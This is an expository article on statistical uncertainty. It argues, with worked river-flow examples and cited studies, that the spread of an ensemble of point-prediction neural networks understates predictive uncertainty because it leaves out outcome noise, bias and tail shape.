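# Why ensemble spread is a poor measure of predictive uncertainty

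## What a predictive distribution is and how a deep ensemble is built

A neural network that predicts a quantity, such as a price or a temperature, usually outputs one number. People who act on that number often want error bars too. A common way to get them is to train several networks on the same data and measure how much their outputs differ for the same input. The group of networks is called a deep ensemble, and the standard deviation of its members' outputs is the ensemble spread. The spread mainly measures one of two kinds of uncertainty in a prediction, though many users treat it as a measure of how uncertain the prediction is overall.

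Gallant and Wilson (2026), in *Ranked Right, Sized Wrong*, trained ten networks to predict the daily flow of rivers in 269 catchments in western Canada (a catchment is the land that drains into one river). Each network takes a year of rain and temperature records, plus fixed facts such as the catchment's area and slope, and outputs the next day's flow. The forecast is the average of the ten outputs, and hydrologists commonly report the spread of the outputs as its uncertainty.

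After a certain kind of weather, an imaginary river carries 80 cubic metres of water per second on nine days out of ten. On the tenth, a storm stalls over the headwaters and it carries 280. The average flow is 100 and the standard deviation is 60. Someone who asks how unsure the forecast for tomorrow is may want to know how well the forecaster knows the average, or how far tomorrow's flow could fall from it. The forecaster knows the average quite well with thirty years of records and badly with two. Tomorrow's flow could still be 20 below the average or 180 above it, however long the records are. Heskes's *Practical confidence and prediction intervals* made this distinction for neural networks in the 1990s. A confidence interval is a range for the average outcome, and a prediction interval is a range for the next single outcome. Anyone deciding whether to put up flood barriers needs the prediction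 interval.

### Point predictions and predictive distributions

A point prediction is a single number for a given input, here the average flow of 100. A predictive distribution gives a probability to every possible outcome, here 90% to a flow of 80 and 10% to a flow of 280. For a real river, it would be a smooth curve over all flows. The average can be calculated from the distribution, but different distributions can have the same average. For example, a river that carried exactly 100 every day would also average 100.

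A quantile is the value that the outcome stays at or below with a stated probability. For the imaginary river, the 50% quantile (the median) is 80 and the 95% quantile is 280. The tail is the part of the distribution that holds rare, extreme outcomes, here the flood.

A predictive distribution can be wrong, so forecasters check it against what happens. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance of flood on a thousand different days, the river floods on about a hundred of them. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside a forecaster's intervals, which can be compared with the share the intervals were meant to contain. Heskes tested intervals meant to contain 68% of outcomes on 1,000 points from a made-up problem. His intervals contained 65% of the points, and those from a simpler method contained 58%.

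Intervals can have good coverage overall and poor coverage on some inputs. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, distinguish marginal coverage, which averages over all inputs, from conditional coverage, which has to hold for almost every input separately. Suppose the snowmelt season takes up a fifth of the year. Intervals that contain the flow on every day outside that season, but on only half the days within it, have 90% coverage over the year. Even an interval with the right conditional coverage can leave out the tail. On the imaginary river, an interval from 70 to 90 has exactly 90% coverage and misses every flood.

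The two questions about tomorrow's flow correspond roughly to aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is scatter in the outcome that would remain even if we knew the true relation between input and outcome. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about that relation, which more data or a better model could reduce. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means "head" or "tail". Someone who knows no Swahili may give even odds in both cases, but a dictionary can settle only the question about the word. Similarly, a forecaster who is quite sure that the chance of a flood is 10% has almost no epistemic uncertainty but plenty of aleatoric uncertainty.

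The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than the definitions suggest. If the forecaster added rain radar over the headwaters to the inputs, the stalled storm would be visible, and scatter that had counted as aleatoric would disappear. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, therefore describe the split as a modelling convention, because the same variability can fall on either side depending on the model and the inputs. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some uncertainty is neither aleatoric nor reducible by any amount of the usual data, although one observation of a different kind would remove it. A flow record with no floods seems to be such a case. More dry years add little about how the river behaves in a flood, but one measured flood might add a great deal. The terms still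 work well enough once the inputs are fixed, as they are on the imaginary river.

### What squared error rewards, and what a proper scoring rule rewards

Most networks that output one number train on squared error. The loss, meaning the penalty that training tries to make small, is the square of the difference between the output and what happened. Write m for the network's output at some input, and μ and σ² for the true average and variance of the outcome there. The expected loss is then

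(m − μ)² + σ².

The variance σ² does not depend on m, so the best output is the average, m = μ. On the imaginary river the expected loss is (m − 100)² + 3,600, which is 4,000 for an output of 80 and 3,600 for an output of 100, a flow the river never has. Training therefore pushes the output towards 100, and representing the standard deviation of 60 would not lower the loss. A real network only estimates the average, since its data and flexibility are limited. Gallant and Wilson's networks used a version of this loss that divides each river's errors by that river's own variability. This keeps the most variable rivers from dominating training, but the target is still an average.

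The best point forecast depends on the loss. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, shows that it is the mean of the forecaster's predictive distribution under squared error and the median under absolute error. For the imaginary river, these are 100 and 80. In Gneiting's simulation of a volatile asset price, the median is less than half the mean. He argues that forecasts should be distributions, and that anyone who asks for a single number should say which feature of the distribution they want.

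Training a network to output a distribution needs a loss that rewards the right distribution, and some plausible losses don't. Suppose the penalty is one minus the probability a forecaster gave to whatever happened. On the imaginary river, where the chance of a flood is 10%, forecasting 10% gives an average penalty of 0.18. Forecasting 0% gives only 0.10, so this loss rewards ignoring the flood risk. The logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the same probability, does not have this defect. Its average penalty is 0.33 for a forecast of 10%, 0.47 for 1% and 0.44 for 30%.

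A score is called a proper scoring rule if, on average, no forecast beats the true distribution. The idea came from meteorology, where Glenn Brier looked in 1950 for a score that forecasters could not improve by misreporting what they believed. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, explain that these rules evaluate forecasts of the whole distribution of outcomes at a given input, much as squared error evaluates forecasts of the average. They also show that, in a certain sense, no other losses can do this. The two most important proper rules for numerical outcomes are the logarithmic score, which machine-learning papers call negative log-likelihood (NLL), and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which is measured in the outcome's own units. Different proper rules can rank the same two imperfect forecasts differently.

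### Building a deep ensemble

The standard way to build a deep ensemble comes from *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016). The method separately trains several copies of one network design, five by default. Each copy starts from different random weights and trains on the whole training set in a different random order. Because a neural network's loss has many local minima, the copies end up as somewhat different functions, even though they share the same design and data.

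Older methods also varied the training data. Heskes trained each of 25 networks on a bootstrap sample, a set of the same size as the original data, drawn from it at random with replacement. Such a sample contains only about 63% of the distinct data points, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this made their networks worse. Random initial weights and shuffling gave their networks enough variety.

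The name "deep ensemble" covers two methods that differ in what each member outputs. In the 2017 recipe, each member outputs a predictive distribution. For numerical outcomes, it outputs a mean and a variance and trains on negative log-likelihood. The ensemble then pools the members' distributions with equal weight. In a point-prediction ensemble, each member outputs one number and trains on squared error, and the spread of those numbers is the only uncertainty estimate. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues wrote that squared error does not capture predictive uncertainty. They described the variance of point predictions as a common heuristic and found that learned variance performed better in their experiments.

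The name is now used for both kinds. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a study of networks that stand in for engineering simulations, uses "deep ensemble" for members that have no output for the scatter. It warns that their spread is not automatically a total predictive uncertainty or a calibrated error interval. Gallant and Wilson distinguish the two kinds. Their ten networks are point predictors that differ only in random seed, the number that fixes the initial weights and the data order. They note that such an ensemble does not define a full predictive distribution, and that scatter in the outcome adds to the forecast's errors but not to the spread.

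The two kinds behave very differently on the imaginary river. Suppose ten point predictors have trained on long records and their outputs lie between 97 and 103, with a standard deviation of 2. *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) describes a naive way to turn these outputs into a prediction interval by treating them as a sample from a normal distribution. The resulting 90% interval runs from about 97 to 103. This is a reasonable interval for the average, but its coverage is zero because it contains neither 80 nor 280.

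Suppose each member also outputs a variance and learns the correct value of 3,600. The variance of the pooled forecast is the average of the members' variances plus the variance of their means, or 3,600 + 4. The standard deviation is about 60, which is right, but the shape is still wrong because each member assumes a normal distribution. Under a normal distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 60, a flow of 280 or more has a chance of about one in 740, when the true chance is one in ten. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues suggest more flexible or heavier-tailed distributions where the normal is too restrictive.

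### "Ensemble" in weather forecasting

Part of the appeal of ensemble spread may come from weather forecasting, where the term has another meaning. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has issued ensemble forecasts since 1992. According to ECMWF's *Fact sheet*, each forecast consists of 51 simulations. One uses the best available data and an unaltered model, and the other 50 start from slightly different initial conditions and use slightly altered models. Each simulation is one way the weather could go, so the range across them is meant as a range of outcomes. If five of fifty simulations end in a flood, the forecaster can put the chance of a flood at around 10%.

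The members of a point-prediction ensemble all estimate the same average. None of the ten river networks outputs a flood, because a flood is not the average, and the share of members that output 280 gives no information about how often 280 occurs. The meaning of "ensemble" varies even more widely. Bleichrodt, Ryan and colleagues (2024), in *Assembling ensembling*, found that epidemiologists tend to use the word for several disease models combined into one forecast, and others use it for merged data sets.

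Some recent systems contain ensembles in both senses. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) presents FGN, a weather model from Google DeepMind. FGN has four independently trained networks, as in a deep ensemble. Each is trained on the CRPS and takes in random numbers at every step of a forecast, so it can produce many different futures. In the paper's evaluation, each network produces 14 futures, for 56 members in all. Alet and colleagues use the separately trained networks to represent epistemic uncertainty and the random numbers to represent aleatoric uncertainty. The 56 members give a forecaster a range of outcomes, but most machine-learning ensembles have only the equivalent of the four networks, without the random numbers.

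### The argument against ensemble spread

The case against ensemble spread as a measure of predictive uncertainty concerns ensembles that make point predictions of numerical outcomes. The argument is that their spread shows how precisely the data and the training procedure determine the average outcome, but carries little information about how widely outcomes scatter around that average or how likely extreme ones are. This does not apply in the same way to ensembles whose members output distributions, or to sets of sampled futures like ECMWF's. It also does not apply to yes-or-no outcomes, because the average of an outcome coded as 0 or 1 is the probability of a 1, and squared error on that probability is a proper scoring rule, as Lakshminarayanan and colleagues point out. Errors are often larger where members disagree more, so the spread can help rank predictions by reliability even when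 it is far too small. Gallant and Wilson found that the spread was both useful for ranking and far too small in the rivers they studied. When members output distributions, disagreement between them can also widen the tails of the pooled forecast.

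## Uncertainty about the average and spread of outcomes

The argument against ensemble spread has four steps. "Noise" here means the aleatoric scatter of outcomes.

1. A network that trains on squared error estimates the average outcome for each input.
2. The members of a point-prediction ensemble are therefore repeated estimates of one average, and their spread measures how much the estimate varies from one training run to the next.
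3. The variance of the next outcome is the average noise variance plus the variance of the estimated average.
4. The spread therefore captures only the uncertainty about the average and leaves out the noise.

Most of the argument depends on the sum in step 3. It comes from a general result, the law of total variance, which takes a few lines to prove. Suppose a forecaster has several versions of the relation between input and outcome and considers them equally plausible. At the input in question, version k gives an average outcome m_k and a noise variance s_k². Let m̄ be the average of all the m_k. If version k is the true one, the outcome Y differs from m̄ by

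Y − m̄ = (Y − m_k) + (m_k − m̄).

The square of the right-hand side is (Y − m_k)² + (m_k − m̄)² + 2(Y − m_k)(m_k − m̄). Within any one version, m_k − m̄ is a fixed number and Y − m_k averages to zero, so the product of the two also averages to zero. The average of (Y − m_k)² within version k is s_k². Averaging over the versions as well leaves

variance of Y = average of the s_k² + variance of the m_k.

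The proof doesn't require a normal distribution. In *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles*, Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2022) write the variance of a deep ensemble in the same form, with each member as one version. In the imaginary river example, the average of the s_k² was 3,600 and the variance of the m_k was 4. Members that output single numbers supply the m_k but no s_k², so using their spread as the whole uncertainty amounts to setting the noise to zero.

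### A worked example

Suppose the outcomes have normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 10, and the ensemble spread is 2. Suppose also that the spread correctly measures how far the ensemble's average is likely to be from the true average. This assumption is generous because it ignores errors that all the members share. The total predictive variance is 10² + 2² = 104, so the predictive standard deviation is about 10.2.

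For a normal distribution, a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations on each side of the mean. A 95% interval calculated from the spread alone is therefore the prediction plus or minus 3.92, but it contains about 30% of outcomes. The correct interval is the prediction plus or minus 20.

More training data makes this interval worse. If more data cut the spread to 0.5, the interval would shrink to plus or minus 0.98 and contain about 8% of outcomes. The forecast would still be slightly better, because its total standard deviation would fall from 10.2 to 10.0. With unlimited data, the interval's coverage would fall to zero.

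The table shows how the result depends on the size of the spread when the noise stays at 10.

| Ensemble spread | Total standard deviation | "95%" interval from the spread alone | Outcomes inside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10.0 | ±0.98 | 8% |
| 2 | 10.2 | ±3.9 | 30% |
| 5 | 11.2 | ±9.8 | 62% |
| 10 | 14.1 | ±19.6 | 83% |
| 20 | 22.4 | ±39.2 | 92% |

The ensemble spread must be about one and a half times the noise before the interval contains even 90% of outcomes. This can happen when data are very scarce or the noise is small, but not when the model estimates the average precisely and outcomes vary a lot.

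Sluijterman and colleagues tested ensembles on more realistic data, using simulated versions of standard benchmark data sets. Each ensemble had five networks that output a mean and a variance. They computed two 80% intervals from each ensemble, one from the spread alone and one that also included the learned noise. The average widths were 6.4 and 21.1 on concrete strength data, 2.2 and 10.4 on power plant data, and 3.0 and 7.2 on Boston house prices. The spread was far from negligible in these cases, but it would have been a poor substitute for the total uncertainty.

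### The right variance can still give the wrong tail

Adding the noise variance corrects the width of the interval but doesn't determine the shape of the distribution. Suppose the outcomes follow Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard example of a heavy-tailed distribution, rescaled to have the same average and variance as the normal distribution in the example. It looks like a normal distribution in the middle, but extreme values are much more likely.

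A 95% interval that assumes a normal distribution would contain about 96% of these outcomes, so a coverage check at that level would find nothing wrong. But about 0.6% of outcomes are more than four standard deviations from the average under the Student t, compared with about 0.006% under the normal distribution. For a quantity measured daily, that means about twice a year instead of about once in 43 years.

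Two processes can have the same average and variance even if four-standard-deviation outcomes happen twice a year in one and almost never in the other. Squared error gives a network the same target for both, because the averages are equal. With the same amount of data, the spread of an ensemble would also be much the same, since it depends mainly on the amount of data and the variance of the noise. An ensemble of point predictions therefore can't distinguish the two processes.

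The shape of the distribution seems to matter less for ordinary coverage. Sluijterman and colleagues found that non-normal noise noticeably affected the coverage of their intervals, but much less than a large bias in the networks did. Assuming a normal distribution is often good enough for an 80% interval, but probably not for setting the height of a flood barrier.

### Confidence intervals and prediction intervals

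Statisticians have long used separate intervals for the average and for the next outcome. If 25 measurements of a quantity have a standard deviation of 10, the standard error of their average is 10/√25 = 2. With 400 measurements it is 0.5, and these are the two spreads in the worked example. The average of the 400 plus or minus 0.98 is a 95% confidence interval for the average, but it would contain far fewer than 95% of further measurements. A prediction interval for the next measurement uses the variance σ² + σ²/n, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and n is the number of measurements. As n grows, σ²/n shrinks toward zero and σ² remains.

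In Sluijterman and colleagues' definitions for neural networks, the 95% refers to imagined repetitions of the whole procedure, from collecting the data to training the networks.

For his ensembles of networks, Heskes split the error of a prediction into two parts:

outcome − prediction = (true average − prediction) + noise.

The two parts are independent, so their variances add. He used the variance between his networks only for the confidence interval, and estimated the noise separately. To do this, he measured the networks' errors on the points left out of their bootstrap samples, subtracted the ensemble's variance from the squared errors, and fitted a small extra network to the remainder to estimate the noise variance at each input.

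The simpler method that had lower coverage in Heskes's test left out the ensemble's variance and estimated the noise from errors on the training points, which tend to be too small. Heskes attributed most of the difference in coverage to his better noise estimate. The ensemble's variance, the other component of his method, was useful mainly where there were few training points. Beyond the edge of the training data, his intervals kept widening, while those of the simpler method stayed about the same width. He assumed that his networks had no systematic bias, and acknowledged that this generally makes the confidence intervals too narrow.

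### Two kinds of error bar for random forests

Random forests are a clear precedent because statisticians have developed both kinds of interval for them. A random forest consists of many decision trees, each trained on its own bootstrap sample. Each tree sorts inputs into groups, called leaves, through a series of yes-or-no splits. For a new input, a tree predicts the average outcome of the training examples in the same leaf, and the forest averages the trees' predictions.

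Wager, Hastie and Efron (2013), in *Confidence Intervals for Random Forests*, estimate how much a forest's prediction would change with a new training set. One of their methods is the infinitesimal jackknife. For each training example, it computes the covariance, across the trees, between the number of times the example appears in a tree's sample and that tree's prediction. The sum of these squared covariances estimates the variance of the forest's prediction. An example that strongly influences the trees adds a lot to the sum. The method uses the forest's existing trees, so it needs no extra training.

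They tried it on the fuel consumption of cars, with 314 cars for training and 78 for testing. Error bars of one standard error generally did not reach the actual mileage, and they took this as a sign of noise that the forest could not explain from its seven features. The bars tended to be longer for cars whose mileage the forest got badly wrong, so their length carried some information about errors. One exception was the 1982 Dodge Rampage, a mix between a passenger car and a truck, whose mileage the forest predicted almost perfectly but with large error bars of 2 miles per gallon in each direction.

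*Quantifying Uncertainty in Random Forests via Confidence Intervals and Hypothesis Tests* (2014) describes similar intervals as a reasonable range for where the prediction might fall after training on new data. These intervals apply to the forest's expected prediction, which may differ from the true average outcome. A forest that makes the same error on every data set can therefore have short error bars that miss the true average.

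Many users have nonetheless treated such error bars as prediction intervals. In *Multivariate Prediction Intervals for Random Forests*, Folie and Hutchinson (2022) cite six works, one co-written by Hutchinson, that did this with jackknife estimates on subjects including battery health and air quality. Folie and Hutchinson also plot the jackknife estimate against the actual error for two simple test functions, and find that the estimate can be far too small.

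*Quantile Regression Forests* (Meinshausen, 2006) shows how to estimate the range of outcomes with a random forest. An ordinary forest keeps only the average outcome in each leaf, while Meinshausen's version keeps all the outcomes. For a new input, the method finds the leaf that the input reaches in each tree. Each training example in that leaf gets a weight of one divided by the number of examples there, and examples elsewhere get zero. The method then averages the weights over all the trees. The weighted average of the training outcomes is the forest's usual prediction. Their weighted distribution estimates the whole predictive distribution, and quantiles can be read from it directly.

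Meinshausen proves that, under certain conditions, this estimate approaches the true distribution as the data grow. Wager and colleagues' confidence intervals instead shrink towards zero width, as they should. Of 506 Boston house prices, 10 fell outside Meinshausen's 95% prediction intervals, when about 25 would be expected to. In a data set of fuel use in American states, five of the 51 entries fell outside. The width of the intervals also varied a lot within a data set. On some days, the method could predict the next day's ozone level about five times more accurately than on others.

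### When the spread can match the error

Weather forecasters routinely compare the spread of an ensemble with the error of its average and expect the two to be about equal. This is reasonable if the true outcome and the ensemble members are exchangeable. Bröcker and Kantz (2011), in *The concept of exchangeability in ensemble forecasting*, call random quantities exchangeable if reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. For a forecast, this means that the true outcome is statistically indistinguishable from the ensemble members.

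The relation between spread and error is easy to derive in the simplest case. Suppose the outcome and the M members are independent draws from one distribution with variance v. The outcome differs from the centre of the distribution with variance v, and the average of the members differs from it with variance v/M. The expected squared error of the average is therefore

v + v/M = v(M + 1)/M.

With ten members, the typical error should be about 1.05 times the spread. *GenCast* (2023) and *FourCastNet 3* (2025), which present machine-learning weather models that generate many possible forecasts, use this relation to define a spread-skill ratio. The ratio is the spread, with the small correction for the number of members, divided by the error, and it should be close to 1. Gallant and Wilson apply the same correction to their river networks.

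*Are We Misdiagnosing Ensemble Forecast Reliability?* (Dirkson and Buehner, 2025) lists three conditions that exchangeability requires over many forecasts. The members and the outcome must have the same average and the same variance, and the covariance between two members must equal the covariance between a member and the outcome. A point-prediction ensemble whose members all output the true average outcome for each day satisfies the conditions on averages and covariances. It fails the condition on variance because its outputs vary less from day to day than the outcomes do. The difference in variance equals the noise variance, so an ensemble that estimates the average perfectly still fails the test for exchangeability, and it fails by a wider margin when the outcomes are noisier.

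It helps to divide each member's error into a part that all the members share and a part of its own. The shared part cancels when one member is compared with another, as Gallant and Wilson point out, so the spread only reflects the members' own errors. The spread-skill ratio is 1 when

variance of the members' own errors = noise variance + variance of the shared error.

Training on squared error gives no reason to expect this equality, although it can occur by chance.

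If the noise is negligible, the prediction interval and the confidence interval coincide, and the spread at least measures the right kind of uncertainty. The clearest case is a network that imitates a deterministic simulation, because the simulation always gives the same output for the same input. Even then, the spread can be the wrong size. If the members had no errors in common, the average of ten members would have an error of only about a third of the spread. The spread is about right when the shared and individual errors are similar in size, and too small when the errors are mostly shared.

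Another exception is to step 1 of the argument, that members estimate the average. Folie and Hutchinson grow their trees to full depth, which leaves very few training examples in each leaf, so each tree's output is close to a single past outcome, including its noise. Disagreement between the trees therefore contains much of the scatter of outcomes, unlike the jackknife estimate for the forest's average. Folie and Hutchinson still multiply the spread between trees by a correction factor, chosen from the errors on examples that the trees did not train on. The resulting intervals contained about 68% of outcomes, as intended. On real data, however, a few outcomes were much further from the predictions than the intervals would lead a reader to expect. The correction factor also rose sharply for intervals meant to contain more than about 90% of outcomes, which is consistent with heavy tails.

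One could also subtract the noise before comparing the spread with the error. Dirkson and Buehner explain that forecasters who check an ensemble against imperfect measurements first subtract the variance of the measurement error from the squared error. In the worked example, subtracting 100 from 104 leaves 4, which is the square of the spread of 2. This is a fair test of whether the spread measures uncertainty about the average, but it requires knowing the noise variance, which the ensemble does not provide. It also changes the question from what the outcome will be to what the average will be. Someone who wants to know the real temperature can ignore a thermometer's error, but the scatter in a river's flow affects how much water reaches a town.

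### Why a matching ratio does not make a forecast reliable

A spread-skill ratio of 1 is necessary for exchangeability but not sufficient. The ratio is averaged over many forecasts, so too much spread in some can offset too little in others. Suppose half of all days are quiet, with a forecast error of standard deviation 5, and half are stormy, with a standard deviation of 20. An ensemble with a constant spread of 14.6 has a ratio of 1 over the year, but its 95% intervals contain practically every outcome on quiet days and about 85% on stormy ones.

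A single day's forecast can't show whether the ensemble spread is a reliable measure of uncertainty. *A probabilistic approach to forecast the uncertainty with ensemble spread* (2015) points out that the error at a given spread varies considerably even when the forecasts are perfectly reliable, so a large error on a day with a small spread may be due to chance. Any check therefore has to group many forecasts together, and the choice of groups affects what it can detect.

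Dirkson and Buehner show that more subtle cancellations are possible. They prove that the expected gap between the ensemble's variance, corrected for M, and its squared error is

−(difference in averages)² + (difference in variances) − 2 × (difference in covariances).

Each difference corresponds to one of the three conditions for exchangeability. The gap is zero if all three differences are zero, but also if they cancel out. For example, an ensemble whose predictions are consistently too low can have zero gap if its members also vary too much.

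Simulations of 100,000 forecasts with 50 members each show that an ensemble's spread can match its error even when it misjudges the chance of extreme outcomes. In one experiment, the members' variance over time was four times that of the truth, and the members also varied together more than they did with the truth. These two faults offset each other, so the spread matched the error. The rank histogram, which counts how often the truth falls in each position among the ordered members, was also flat, which forecasters usually take as a sign of the right amount of spread. Yet the ensemble greatly exaggerated the chance of outcomes in the top 5%. In another experiment, the members' variance was only 0.6 times that of the truth. The spread again matched the error and the histogram was flat, but the ensemble gave extreme events far too little probability.

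Dirkson and Buehner found an example of this outside simulations, in Canada's operational temperature forecasts. They warn that forecasting centres often tune their ensembles by spread and error alone, which can improve the ratio between them while making the forecasts worse. They propose checking the averages, variances and correlations separately instead.

These three checks concern only averages, variances and correlations, so they can't detect a tail of the wrong shape. An ensemble of normal draws could pass all of them against outcomes that follow the Student t distribution above, yet understate the probability of an outcome four standard deviations from the average by a factor of about a hundred.

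## What disagreement between members measures and what it misses

Ensemble spread leaves out the noise, but it could still fully measure epistemic uncertainty, which for a point prediction means uncertainty about the average outcome. It would do so only if every source of error in the estimated average also made the members disagree.

### Where errors in the average come from

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, distinguish five sources of epistemic uncertainty. The table applies them to a network that predicts river flow.

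| Source of error | What it means for a river network | Does a random-start ensemble vary it? |
|---|---|---|
| Random training procedure | Two training runs on the same records end as different functions | Yes |
| Finite data | Another thirty years of weather would have produced a different network | No, all members train on the same records |
| Bias from regularisation | Training smooths away a sharp rise in flow, in much the same way every time | No |
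| Limited capacity | No setting of the weights reproduces the true relation | No, all members share one design |
| Shift in the inputs | A wildfire changes how the catchment sheds water after training has ended | No, although unfamiliar inputs often increase disagreement |

Regularisation refers to techniques, such as stopping training early or penalising large weights, that keep a network from fitting chance patterns in its training data. Most networks need some regularisation when data are limited.

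Randomness in training and finite data make the estimate vary from one attempt to the next, which is called variance. Regularisation and limited capacity push every attempt in roughly the same direction, which is called bias. A random-start ensemble varies only the training procedure, so adding members measures that source of error more precisely but still misses the others. Heskes's bootstrap samples also varied the data, but his networks could still share a bias.

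Ensemble members often disagree more on inputs unlike their training data, because the data do not constrain their predictions there, but no theorem guarantees that the disagreement is as large as the error. Sluijterman and colleagues advise against using confidence intervals to detect unfamiliar inputs, since the assumptions behind the intervals fail where training data are scarce.

### Bias that ends up in the noise estimate

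Jiménez and colleagues show what bias does on a made-up problem with one input x between 0 and 1. The outcome is

y = sin(1 / (5(x + 0.16)³)) + noise,

and the noise has variance x⁴. Between x = 0 and x = 0.4, the curve goes through more than seven full waves with almost no noise. From 0.4 to 1 it falls smoothly, while the standard deviation of the noise climbs to 1, as large as the height of the waves. Most training points also lie on the right. A good measure of epistemic uncertainty should therefore be high on the left, where the function is hard to learn, and low on the right.

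In one experiment, each member of a deep ensemble output a mean and a variance. Regularisation kept the networks from recovering the waves on the left, which they missed in similar ways. The members therefore agreed, and the estimate of epistemic uncertainty stayed low. But the learned noise was high in a region with almost no noise.

Training on negative log-likelihood makes each member's variance output include the error in its mean, as if that error were noise. The variance output with the lowest expected loss is the average squared distance between the outcomes and the network's mean output, which equals the noise variance plus the square of the mean output's distance from the true average. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10 and every member's mean is 15 too low, each member learns a variance of 100 + 225 = 325, or a standard deviation of about 18.

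The total of 325 is still correct as the expected squared error of the forecast, but the split is wrong. A user would conclude that all of it is irreducible scatter, when a better network could remove more than two-thirds of it. A point-prediction ensemble gives a worse estimate because it has no variance output that could absorb the error, so its estimate omits the 225 entirely. Even with a variance output, the total can come out too small if the network overfits, because its errors on the training data are then smaller than its errors on new data.

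Jiménez and colleagues simulated 20 data sets and trained ten networks on each to find out how much variance an ensemble should show. Across data sets of 100 points, the variance of the predictions averaged 0.041, compared with 0.007 for a deep ensemble trained on a single data set. With 500 points, the figures were 0.013 and 0.004. These ratios are rough because the standard deviations of the ensemble's figures were larger than their means. An ensemble trained on bootstrap samples did no better, with a variance of 0.006 for 100 points.

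The ensemble's average bias was 0.147 with 100 data points and 0.100 with 500. Both are larger than the standard deviations implied by its reported variances, about 0.08 and 0.06. With more data, the members agreed more closely on the left, but their shared error persisted. Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating estimates of epistemic uncertainty as lower bounds on the reducible uncertainty. They took the problem from earlier work and chose it because one side is hard to learn. The result therefore shows that the failure can happen, but not how common it is, though they also found it in a large real data set.

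### How much of the variance comes from training

Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, reach a more favourable result. They study classification, where a network outputs a probability for each class. They measure disagreement as the entropy of the members' average prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions. Entropy is higher when a prediction spreads its probability more evenly over the classes. If two members both give even odds to cat and dog, the measure is zero. If one is almost sure of cat and the other almost sure of dog, the measure is high, because their average gives even odds while each member is nearly certain.

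One way to separate the effect of the data from the effect of the training procedure is to make several versions of the training set, each giving the examples different random weights, and train several networks from different random starts on each version. With 25 versions and 25 starts, this takes 625 networks.

A small example, with variances in place of entropies, shows how the separation works. Suppose two networks trained on version A give one class probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8, and two trained on version B give it 0.7 and 0.9. The training part is the variance of the networks around their own version's average, which is 0.01. The data part is the variance of the two averages, 0.7 and 0.8, which is 0.0025. The two parts add up to 0.0125, the variance of all four predictions.

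Jain and Bates found that the training part of the variance was larger than the data part on all four of their tasks. The data part was 0.11 times the training part on CIFAR-10 (50,000 small photographs in ten classes), 0.30 times on ImageNet (1.28 million photographs), 0.37 times on a set of news articles and 0.66 times on a set of only 900 images of skin lesions. The disagreement in an ordinary deep ensemble was 0.84 to 0.98 times the training part and ranked the test examples in nearly the same order. From these figures, an ordinary ensemble appears to capture about half of the combined variance on the skin lesions and nearly nine-tenths on CIFAR-10.

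This conflicts less with Jiménez and colleagues than it seems. The theory assumes that some setting of the network's weights is exactly right, so Jain and Bates divide the variance into two parts and leave out bias. In the news article and skin lesion tasks, every network was also built on the same pretrained model, and neither part of the variance includes that model's errors.

There is a further complication when the forecast is the ensemble's average. Sluijterman and colleagues write the variance of an average of M members as

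data variance + training variance / M.

Averaging shrinks the training variance but not the data variance, because every member trained on the same data. In their simulation of concrete strength, they estimated a training variance of 6.45 and a data variance of 6.02, so the data account for about half of a single network's variance. Averaging five networks reduces the training variance to 1.29, which brings the total to 7.31, and the data account for 82% of it. An ensemble therefore removes most of the training variance from its forecast, although Jain and Bates find that part to be the largest. The variance between the members, 6.45, is close to 7.31 here only because the training and data variances happen to be similar.

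Sluijterman and colleagues had already tried to restore the missing data part in 2022, with a method they call bootstrapped deep ensembles. It works as follows:

1. Train each member as usual, and save a copy of it when 70% of the training is done.
2. Use the finished member's own mean and variance to simulate a new outcome for every training input.
3. Go back to the saved copy and repeat the last 30% of the training on the simulated outcomes.
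4. Use the squared difference between the retrained member and the original, averaged over members, as the estimate of the data variance.

Starting from the saved copy keeps the retrained network close to the original, so the difference between them mostly reflects the new outcomes rather than training randomness. The method requires 30% more training and running twice as many networks for each prediction.

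The coverage of 80% confidence intervals was checked at each test input over 100 simulated data sets. For concrete strength, the method's coverage was typically off by about 16 percentage points, compared with 29 for an ordinary deep ensemble. The method was better on seven of eight data sets. Prediction intervals improved less, from a typical gap of about 12 points to 9 on concrete strength, because noise makes up most of their width. At some inputs the networks had a large bias, and the intervals had low coverage under both methods.

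The data part matters most when data are scarce. In simulations based on a large protein data set, Sluijterman and colleagues found that it was the larger part of the variance below about 5,000 training points and remained significant well beyond that. This fits the high ratio on the 900 skin images. Data set size is not the only factor, though, because the ratio on ImageNet was almost three times the ratio on CIFAR-10.

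### Averages agree more than their members

The amount of disagreement also depends on what counts as a member. Someone with 24 trained networks can treat them as 24 members, average their forecasts in pairs to get 12 members, or average them in groups of 12 to get two. The final forecast, the average of all 24, is the same in every case. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, did this with 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and found that the members disagreed less as the groups grew.

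For point predictions, averaging networks in groups reduces the disagreement between groups. If the outputs of single networks have variance v, averages of M networks have variance v/M. The standard deviation of averages of 12 is about 3.5 times smaller than that of single networks, and it approaches zero as the groups grow. Kirsch shows that the total disagreement among all the networks is the sum of the disagreement between groups and the disagreement within them. Growing the groups moves disagreement from between them to within them, where the group averages don't show it.

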